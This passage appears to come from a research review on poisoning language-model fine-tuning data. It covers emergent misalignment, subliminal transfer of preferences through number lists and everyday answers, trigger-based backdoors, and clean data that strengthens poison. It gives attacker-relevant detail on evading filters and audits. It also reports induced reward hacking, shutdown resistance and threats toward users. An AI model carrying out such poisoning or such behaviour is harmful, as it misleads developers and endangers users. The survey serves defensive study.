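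A very small amount of data can also be enough if it appears in a distinctive context. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset from an earlier experiment, in which 90 question-and-answer pairs matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Each pair was harmless in itself; one, for example, named Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 asked for the same unusual answer format. They made up 2.9% of the dataset, alongside 3,000 ordinary examples. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. With the format, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name, and 11% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned.

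The team tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to every training example to make the strange behaviour seem expected. The instruction here was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the model then rarely or never called itself Hitler without the instruction. With the instruction, it did so almost every time. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character made the model call itself Hitler.

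### Does the clean data create the separation?

A model can learn to confine its bad behaviour to prompts containing a particular cue, even when its fine-tuning data includes no good examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful medical advice alone, with the same formatting instruction in every prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time when the test questions included the instruction, and 0.0–1.0% when they did not. The rates were similar when benign medical data was added to the training, at 11.8–21.8% and 0.2–0.5%.

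Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary goes too far, because all three models were already trained assistants that had seen many good answers without the formatting instruction. The dataset also contained only 423 benign examples to 1,247 harmful ones. The experiment does show that misalignment can stay hidden even if a developer adds no clean data during fine-tuning. A poisoner could hide it deliberately by giving all the harmful examples a common feature.

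The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6–16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction. Saxena attributes this to ideas about risk and return running through so much general knowledge that a model cannot easily isolate them. Rewording the instruction for the medical model roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers but left it at 10% or more, so the model was responding to more than the instruction's exact wording.

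These results show that the 25% and 75% thresholds describe only how much bad data must be mixed with one particular kind of clean data before a bad persona shows on ordinary questions. The model may acquire the persona from far less bad data.

### Persona or general damage?

Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier training, so some misaligned answers might come from damaged safeguards rather than a bad persona. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on two harmless datasets. One consisted of 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other consisted of 200 correct answers that all mentioned excrement, for instance when discussing manure or medical samples.

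On the standard eight questions, 5.88% of the coherent answers were misaligned after training on the first dataset and 4.52% after the second. Another group had reported about 4% after training on insecure code. If harmless data has as large an effect, the misalignment may not be specific to insecure code. After the training on tastes, the model gave incoherent answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, which suggests that the training did some general damage.

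The same team showed how much misalignment rates depend on the judge model and the scoring cutoff. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the rate for one set of answers rose from 3.7% to 8.0%. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 27% if a score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42% if it counted as misaligned. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

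General damage cannot easily explain the largest effects. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o went from zero to 20% misaligned answers and GPT-4.1 from zero to about 50%, while the same amount of training on secure code left both almost unchanged. The objection is much stronger for small models that give misaligned answers only a few per cent of the time. Nadaf's own fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model supports it. The model gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. If anything, this reverses the contrast that first suggested a role for intention.

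In larger models too, an innocent reason for insecure code in the training data can limit misalignment without fully preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions had a similar educational framing. A model trained on secure code gave almost none.

Gupta and colleagues say their results do not distinguish between damaged safeguards, a persona and other explanations. Their datasets were harmless but not neutral, because a person who insists on ugly buildings or brings excrement into every answer is a recognisable character. Training on such a character could move a model towards other provocative ones.

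Nadaf's main experiment provides more direct evidence for a persona. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the Qwen model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences largely overlapped across medicine, code and two other domains, which suggests a shared representation of a reckless speaker.

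Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while blocking this representation. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking a random part of the model's activity, equal in size, made no difference. When Nadaf added the representation to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The blocking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it had nothing to generalise. Adding the representation shows that it can cause broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning normally causes misalignment this way. Still, the experiment and the similar steering results in GPT-4o make a persona the best available explanation for the large effects, though damaged safeguards may account for many of the small ones.

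Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it was spread over four subjects than when it was concentrated in one. The increase was larger than the variety of the data alone would explain. This would make sense if the model were learning a persona, since bad advice about medicine, money and sport has little in common except the kind of person who would give it. An attacker could therefore partly make up for having less bad data by spreading it over more subjects.

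Harmless data can also cause misalignment when a model applies what it learned in the wrong context. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on about 1,000 examples in which it was appropriate to choose by sex, such as breeding livestock. The models then gave misaligned answers to 29–51% of questions about gender equality, up from 0.6–3.4%. On the eight standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers never exceeded 2%.

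Bakman and colleagues attribute this narrow change to the model applying a learned habit in the wrong setting. A villainous persona or a general loss of safeguards would have caused a broader change. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding good examples about privacy reliably helped, but adding general safety data did not, even when it outnumbered the training examples four to one. A poisoner could exploit such misapplied habits with data that contains nothing for a filter to remove.

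A single misalignment rate can hide these differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, compares each with the original model, and also tests for lost ability. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in different ways, and some with low rates had changed a great deal in one respect. Wang and colleagues had also found that code-trained models were more likely to talk about wanting control, while advice-trained models were more likely to endanger the user.

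### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question the quick repairs that Wang and colleagues reported. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples restored the model's alignment, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again, and they report that the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared. It is somewhat unclear how much of the repair was lost, because the paper also describes a return to alignment soon after the lengths were matched.

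*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared several remedies on the same Qwen model, controlling for length. The training data contained 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. Epifano deleted some of the bad answers, or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions of similar length, and then trained the model from the same starting point each time. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to 56 questions, averaged over three runs.

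| Change to the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| A quarter of the bad answers deleted | 26.8% |
| The same quarter corrected | 19.5% |
| Half of the bad answers deleted | 26.3% |
| The same half corrected | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers barely reduced misalignment. The models in the last two rows trained on the same 3,424 bad answers, but the one with deletions gave almost twice as many misaligned answers as the other. This may be partly because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with deletions trained on each remaining bad answer about a third more often. The larger reason is probably that correct medical answers directly counteract the bad ones, while general conversation does not.

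Correction also worked on models that had already learned the bad advice. Epifano trained the models with a 28.5% rate for another 107 steps. Training on corrected answers reduced the rate to 2.4%, while training on the same number of ordinary conversations, chosen to have answers of similar length, reduced it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as the corrections, reducing the rate to 2.5%, so a developer would need to know only the subject of the bad examples, not exactly which ones they were.

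Finding the bad examples is harder when nobody knows the subject. Epifano's attempt to trace the most influential ones automatically did worse than asking a language model which answers looked most harmful. But asking a language model would miss data like the livestock examples, which look harmless. The repair may also be incomplete. On new medical questions, the models trained on correct answers recovered most of the original model's quality, but not all. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that prompts resembling the bad training data could still bring out broader misalignment, which Epifano did not test.

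## Preferences passed on through text that never mentions them

The livestock examples and the harmless facts about Hitler were related to the changes they caused, but a model can also pick up a preference from text with no visible connection to it. A filter that checks what a text is about would not catch such text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

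### Number lists that carry a preference

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, usually about 10,000, without showing it the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is "owl" much more often than before the fine-tuning.

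Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and they transferred misalignment as well as preferences for animals. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the transferred misalignment as modest and diffuse.

The GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service used in the original study is no longer available, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work on open models. They compared each student with a control student, whose numbers came from a teacher with no special instruction. In the most striking case, a Qwen2.5 control student with 7 billion parameters named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Trump named him in about 78%. Preferences also passed through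 lists of chess moves, though less strongly.

The effect was far from universal. A Ministral model from the French company Mistral hardly changed, whatever the teacher's preference. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers *less* often after training on numbers from teachers that favored them. The training also damaged Qwen's answers about animals in general. Only about half of those answers named a single animal as requested, down from 99%.

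A simple classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* contrasts such lists with the data that causes emergent misalignment, which people get better at spotting once they understand that models tend to infer a persona from their training examples.

### The role of shared starting weights

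Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the parameters, or weights, that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose that acquiring a trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × d, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's parameters by s = η × Jᵀ × J × d, where η is the size of the step. The product of the two movements shows whether they point the same way:

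s · d = η × |J × d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from other parameters, a different matrix, K, describes how its outputs change with them. The product becomes η × (K × d) · (J × d), which can be positive or negative, so training doesn't reliably move the student towards the trait. This fits the original study, in which a Qwen student learned almost nothing from data that GPT-4o had written.

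The argument does not quite apply to the owl experiment, in which the teacher was given an instruction instead of altered parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts like a fixed direction added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce that direction. It reports supporting evidence that preferences the researchers could not induce by adding such a direction, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not pass to students either. A direction taken from one model also predicted that model's outputs better than it predicted another model's.

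Shared weights help a great deal but are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differ only in their starting parameters or in the order of their pretraining data. They trained many students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both respects, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. An attacker who wants a dependable result from number lists therefore needs to know which model the victim will fine-tune, which is realistic for popular open models but much less so for a company's unreleased one.

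### A dispute over training settings

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is too fragile to pass on preferences reliably. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The number-list effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the team trained all the model's parameters.

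The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a model's role. The team trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% for Qwen without this training, and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The system prompt had become an unintended trigger, like the fish in the poisonous recipes.

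In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the apparent advantage of mid-sized add-ons to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every size, when small add-ons need a higher one. After they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-on transferred the most. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Training larger add-ons on 10,000 lists repeated forty times did not have the same effect, so the variety of the data mattered as well as the amount of training.

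The effect is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, but the same data can have a strong effect under one developer's settings and almost none under another's. Feng and colleagues also point out that direct questions can miss much of the change. Many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the planted animal when replying to everyday requests.

### Ordinary instructions and unrelated models

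Developers are unlikely to train on number lists. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences could pass through answers to Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions such as requests for definitions, summaries and short stories. A teacher model that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote the answers, and the team removed every answer that recognisably referred to what the model favoured. They were motivated partly by the prospect of secretly loyal models.

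They gave each student roughly 50 versions of the prompt "Name your favourite…", with religion, president, leader or country filling the gap, and counted how often it named the planted favourite. A broader count also included closely related answers, such as Christianity instead of Catholicism. The table shows the stricter count for students trained on answers from Gemma 3.

| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
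|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |

Control students were trained on the same teacher's answers to the same instructions, generated without the planted preference. None of them named the target in more than 2% of answers, so the poison caused the change. Three of the four students come from different model families than the teacher, and GPT-4.1 acquired two of the preferences more strongly than Gemma did. Later runs added Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, where the rate of naming the target ranged from 6% to 96%, compared with zero in the controls.

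The results were more uneven when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. GPT-4.1 students named the target in at least 90% of answers for three of the four preferences, but no student named Stalin more than 2% of the time, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not play a Stalin admirer convincingly. The paper gives an average success rate of 51% over all 32 main runs, but its detailed results average 44%. The 51% figure matches the average for only the 16 runs that used Gemma's data.

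An attacker also could not rely on this method to plant every preference. The team made separate datasets for 30 public figures and trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on each. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, mentions rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 figures, including Marie Curie, Nelson Mandela and Neil Armstrong. They rose by less for 12 figures and not at all for seven, including Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso. Figures the model was already positive about tended to gain more, which is consistent with the suggestion by Hillel and colleagues that strengthening an existing tendency is easier than creating a new one.

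Preferences also spread to similar things. OLMo 2 named Catholicism in 42% of its answers and some form of Christianity, including Catholicism, in 92%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, where preference for a similar item often increased more than preference for the intended one. Someone trying to plant loyalty to one organisation might produce a model that favours its competitors too.

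Naming a favourite is a fairly weak sign of a changed disposition. Correct information would not remove the preference as it would a false belief, but the team did not test whether a student that preferred the United Kingdom would slant a policy summary or choose a British supplier. They also changed what a model said about itself, which can differ from how it behaves. After 5,000 poisoned examples, Llama 3.1 answered yes to questions about being conscious 56% of the time, compared with 16% after clean training. It claimed to be smarter than other models or people 100% of the time, up from 10%.

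### Why the preference crossed between families

Shared weights can't explain how Gemma's answers changed GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so a slight slant in wording points them all towards the same country or religion. If so, a stricter definition of subliminal learning would exclude this effect. A commenter on *Subliminal learning across models*, an earlier post about such transfer, prefers the term "subtle generalization" and finds the effect less mysterious because a reader could in principle predict it.

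Two follow-up investigations support this view. According to Feng and colleagues, the investigations found that the Phantom Transfer data kept faint traces of the preference, which both people and language models could often identify by reading the data. The effect of instruction type is further evidence. Answers to open-ended requests, which leave room for a slant, transferred the preference much better than answers to narrower questions.

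One result fits less well. The team also produced answers by adding a direction for the preference to the teacher's internal activity, and left in the explicit references to it. Some of these answers praised God in reply to questions about zoos or wildlife. Yet students trained on answers produced this way usually named the target, or something similar, less than 20% of the time. Draganov and colleagues call this confusing. It suggests that how strong a preference looks to a reader is a poor guide to how much of it a student will absorb.

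### What the filters could and could not do

The team tested 11 defences that work on the data before training. Some looked for unusually frequent words. Others used a language model to pick out suspicious answers, rewrote every answer in new words, or searched for statistical outliers. One was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. In several tests the defender knew the attack's target and method, which a real developer would not know.

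The same word counts and language-model judges had caught other kinds of poison, in several cases all of it. Against Phantom Transfer, neither removed more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as they wrongly removed from clean data. The judge given full details of the attack did flag some traces, such as "Tea. Rain.", a reply to a request for two liquids, which it flagged as pro-British.

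The defences reduced the attack's effect only moderately, and none stopped it reliably. Over 16 combinations of student and target, the planted favourite appeared in 56% of answers after the team deleted a random tenth of the data as a comparison, 48% after filtering by the fully informed judge, and 36% after rewriting. Rewriting probably worked best because it changes the wording of every answer. The trained classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three preferences still appeared in 34–56% of answers.

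However, these tests were very hard for any method that deletes examples, because every answer in the datasets was poisoned. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned answers would still have left only poisoned answers. In a mixed dataset, the same filter would have lowered the poisoned share, which turned out to be what mattered.

The faint traces could also help a developer recognise which preference runs through a whole dataset and reject the dataset. Recognising the preference is easier than deciding which individual answers to delete, though Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human readers could do it. To recover planted biases from number lists, Morgulis and Hewitt had the student model learn a single direction that best explained the lists. They then added this direction to the model's activity and had another model summarise the resulting answers. The summaries described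 the biases accurately, but Morgulis and Hewitt had planted the biases with a similar direction, which may have made them easier to recover.

Most other preventive methods require knowing which trait to prevent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) criticises inoculation prompting for this, because the added instruction has to describe the unwanted trait.

### The share mattered and the count did not

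Draganov and colleagues studied the dose by mixing poisoned answers about Catholicism with clean ones and training Gemma 3 on the result. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Both were 40% poison, so doubling the number of poisoned answers did not increase the effect when the clean answers doubled too. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

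The two results are compatible. Clean text does little to counteract a backdoor, but here the clean and poisoned answers responded to the same kinds of everyday request, so each clean answer pulled the student back towards neutral wording. Clean data also counteracted the poison in the untriggered attacks on preference data.

This evidence is narrower than the evidence on backdoors because it comes from one target, one student model and two dataset sizes, one twice the other. The number of poisoned examples may also matter when all the data is poisoned, since Feng and colleagues needed many more number lists to affect a fully fine-tuned model than one with a small add-on.

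Number lists seem to be even more sensitive to dilution. *Homeopathic Learning* cites an earlier finding that replacing a quarter of the poisoned lists with lists from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped transmission.

*Phantom Transfer* therefore shows a limit of filtering, but it does not show that a very small share of poisoned data is enough to pass on a preference. If an attacker added 52,000 such answers to the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the answers would make up about 2.4% of the total, far below the 40% in the mixing test. Developers who fine-tune on a single downloaded dataset or a single model's output are most at risk. Their risk also depends on the training method, since Feng and colleagues found that the Phantom Transfer data affected models with LoRA add-ons more than fully fine-tuned ones. Draganov and colleagues had used LoRA for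 all their open models.

A trigger can change how clean data affects the attack. In another experiment, half of the 50,000 examples were clean, and the students learned to favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Mentions of the United States had a weaker effect. Filtering and rewriting did not remove this backdoor either. The reverse attack, meant to make the students favour Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism, worked much worse.

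### Audits of the trained models

The team then examined finished models for signs of tampering. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another and a judge scores the conversation, was little help. Under the standard settings, models poisoned to favour Reagan scored 6.2–7.8 out of 10 for behaviour that needs attention, while an unpoisoned Gemma 3 scored 6.4.

Simple questions about the models' favourite thing and their loyalties worked better. GPT-5 judged the answers and concluded that something was wrong with the pro-Reagan models every time, and with the unpoisoned Gemma 30% of the time. But it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any student, and never for two of the four, so a developer would have learned that the model was odd without learning whom it favoured. The unpoisoned Gemma was the only comparison for the two GPT-4.1 students and OLMo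 2, so some of the difference may have come from the models themselves rather than the poisoning.

The triggered version was harder to detect. Using direct questioning, GPT-5 found something wrong with Gemma 3 80% of the time, but with the other three students no more than 20% of the time, and it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

An ordinary test of ability might have revealed the poisoning sooner. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers but 23–36% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma 3's score fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. The losses were much smaller with data from GPT-4.1, so an attacker could largely avoid this warning sign by using a better teacher model. A developer would also need a clean version of the same dataset to know what score to expect.

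## When adding clean data strengthens the poison

A reader could easily miss the traces in the previous section's number lists and everyday answers. Training examples with an obvious meaning can also have effects that nobody would guess from reading them.

In December 2025, several of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They collected 208 now-obsolete names for American birds from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give these names when asked for a bird species, the model began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention (abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026).

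No single example in this dataset looks harmful. A user asks the assistant to name a bird, and it answers "Swallow-tailed Hawk", an old name for a real bird. A filter for false, offensive or biased text has nothing to remove. Every name in the dataset is out of date, but this pattern is visible only across the whole set.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this result, like emergent misalignment, as a shift towards the kind of character who would give such answers. People who used these bird names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, and such a person would also say that the United States has 38 states, as the fine-tuned model did. Such a persona affects the model's opinions as well as its factual answers, and researchers detect it with questions about immigration, the division of labour between men and women, and the number of states.

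The same paper introduced the 90 harmless facts about Hitler that Dubiński and colleagues later reused. It also described "inductive backdoors", in which the model generalises to both the trigger and the behaviour instead of memorising them. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film.

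### Can a reader predict the effect?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can predict such effects by reading the data. They used automated search to build 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples, that looked fairly ordinary but each caused one of eight behaviours in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The behaviours included adopting a nineteenth-century persona, resisting shutdown and threatening the user.

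The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, but named the behaviour the search had aimed for in only 21%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

A version of GPT-5.6 was right in 86% of trials, but that figure overstates its skill. It named the intended behaviour in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

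These datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so they don't show how often ordinary data has such effects. Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when the team trained on the same data again. But 72% of the datasets also caused their intended behaviour in all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also cite an accidental case in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, more dishonest.

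### Number lists that worked only when diluted

A developer who can't judge a dataset by reading it could fine-tune a spare model on it and see what changes. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can pass this test and still plant a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data. They call the effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

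The main experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* used subliminal learning. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers, so the poison contained no German. For the clean data, the same model continued similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

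A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name and never otherwise. The smaller Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

Larger datasets also mean more training steps, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the team trained Qwen on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it still never answered in German. They did not repeat this control for the smaller mixtures. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

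Another experiment kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The student never answered in German when the lists were all clean or all poisoned. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, although a second set of runs with the same share reached only 36.7%.

The effect depended on the trigger. The team removed the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment, and the German answers disappeared in all nine. This probably explains why clean data weakened the preferences in the previous section, which were planted without a trigger. A name in the poisoned prompts lets the model learn both responses instead of having to choose one.

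The attacker also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German in 18% of answers to prompts with the name, and 1,500 produced it in 70%. The minimum also seems to depend on batch size, because 500 poisoned lists no longer worked when the team cut batches from 128 examples to 64 or fewer.

### Personas and misalignment

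The team found the same pattern with broader changes than answering in German. They repeated the bird-name experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model on which the old names alone have little effect. Each poisoned prompt began with the name Michael. The clean prompts began with James or Alice, and their answers were names from Audubon's book that are still in use.

After training on only 600 poisoned examples, Qwen answered in a nineteenth-century persona 8.1% of the time when the prompt contained Michael's name. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for the other names stayed below about 6%. In a control with Gemma, the team kept the total number of examples the same but poisoned only 100 of them. The rate fell from 77.3% to 7.7%, so the extra training alone was not enough to create the persona.

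The judge model was lenient, so these percentages are probably too high. The team checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona and found a coherent persona in 55.5%. Many of the others contained only fragments of old-fashioned language. If the same proportion applied to Qwen, its rate would be about 40%, and a stricter second reader would have put it lower. The fragments also appeared only with Michael's name, so the trigger clearly had an effect.

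For misalignment, the team used examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant satisfies the stated measure of success without doing the task properly. In one example, a user asks for a definition and says that a higher proportion of technical keywords will score better, and the assistant replies with little more than a list of keywords. Every poisoned example had a system prompt that set passing the grading script as the only goal, which is a form of inoculation prompting. The clean examples were Qwen's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

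Each training set had 970 examples, so adding clean ones meant using fewer poisoned ones. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the special prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194, a fifth of the set, were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%, more than twice as high as with the fully poisoned set. Under the ordinary prompt, the model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, about the same as the untrained model.

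The increase is modest, and the team measured each run at its most misaligned point. That choice can't explain most of the difference, because models trained only on clean examples reached just 5.4% when measured the same way. Some of the answers were also seriously harmful. In one, the model advised waiting when a relative worried that a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery.

Another experiment produced much higher rates. The team trained a teacher model to be misaligned whenever a prompt contained Michael's name, then had it write number lists with and without the name. A student trained on 100,000 lists written for Michael gave misaligned answers to 6.4% of prompts with the name. The rate was 70% for a student trained on a mix of about 4,700 such lists and 95,000 clean ones, which the teacher had written for other users. In a larger version of the experiment, the highest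 rate fell from 74.6% to 33.6% when ordinary Qwen, rather than the misaligned teacher, wrote the clean lists. An attacker relying on a developer's own clean data might therefore do considerably worse.

### The clean data has to resemble the poison

Unrelated clean data usually did not strengthen the poison. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca's everyday instructions, the student never answered in German. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the Alpaca answers. General instructions also did not bring out the nineteenth-century persona.

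The clean data that most closely matched the poisoned examples strengthened the poison most. The persona was more common when the clean answers gave the modern names of the same birds than when they named other birds from Audubon's book. In Gemma, the rates were 74% and 32%, respectively, with 200 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000.

With reward hacking, the clean data didn't have to match the poisoned tasks as closely to strengthen the poison. With poison alone, 6.7% of answers under the special prompt were misaligned. Adding Alpaca as the clean data raised this to 9.7%, and adding matching tasks raised it to 15.7%. With mathematics problems, it was 6.0%. The reward-hacking tasks were short and varied, so Alpaca's general instructions may have resembled them enough to have some effect.

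The same effect appeared in a small image classifier. The team added a white patch to training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, then tested whether the patch also made the classifier mistake a 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7. It did so 9.8% of the time when the training data included no clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4. Adding 9,000 pictures of those digits with correct labels and no patch raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

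### A regression account

*Homeopathic Learning* offers an explanation based on ridge regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Ridge regression also penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so when several sets of weights fit the data equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose we want to predict how strongly an answer shows the planted trait, with 1 meaning fully. We use two features, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael). We give the task a strength of 10 because it affects every part of the prompt and answer, and the trigger a strength of 1 because it is one word.

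Every poisoned example contains both features and has a target of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the task alone would fit these examples, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, and its square is 0.01. A weight of 1 on the trigger alone would also fit them, but its square is 1, a hundred times as large. The best solution uses both features, with a weight of about 0.099 on the task and 0.0099 on the trigger. In an ordinary conversation that mentions Michael but contains no number list, the predicted trait is therefore 0.0099, or about 1%.

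A clean example contains the task without the trigger and has a target of 0. Enough of these push the weight on the task towards 0. Training can then fit the poisoned examples only by raising the weight on the trigger towards 1, so the full trait appears in any conversation that mentions Michael.

The general formula for the share of the trait that the trigger carries, L, is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

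Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The penalty has the same effect as adding examples that don't show the trait, where a is the number that contain only the task and c is the number that contain only the trigger. Because the trigger is the weaker feature, c is much larger than a.

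The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. The table compares the formula's results for these values with how often Qwen answered in German when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Poisoned lists | Clean examples | L | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.03 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 number lists | 0.76 | 72% |
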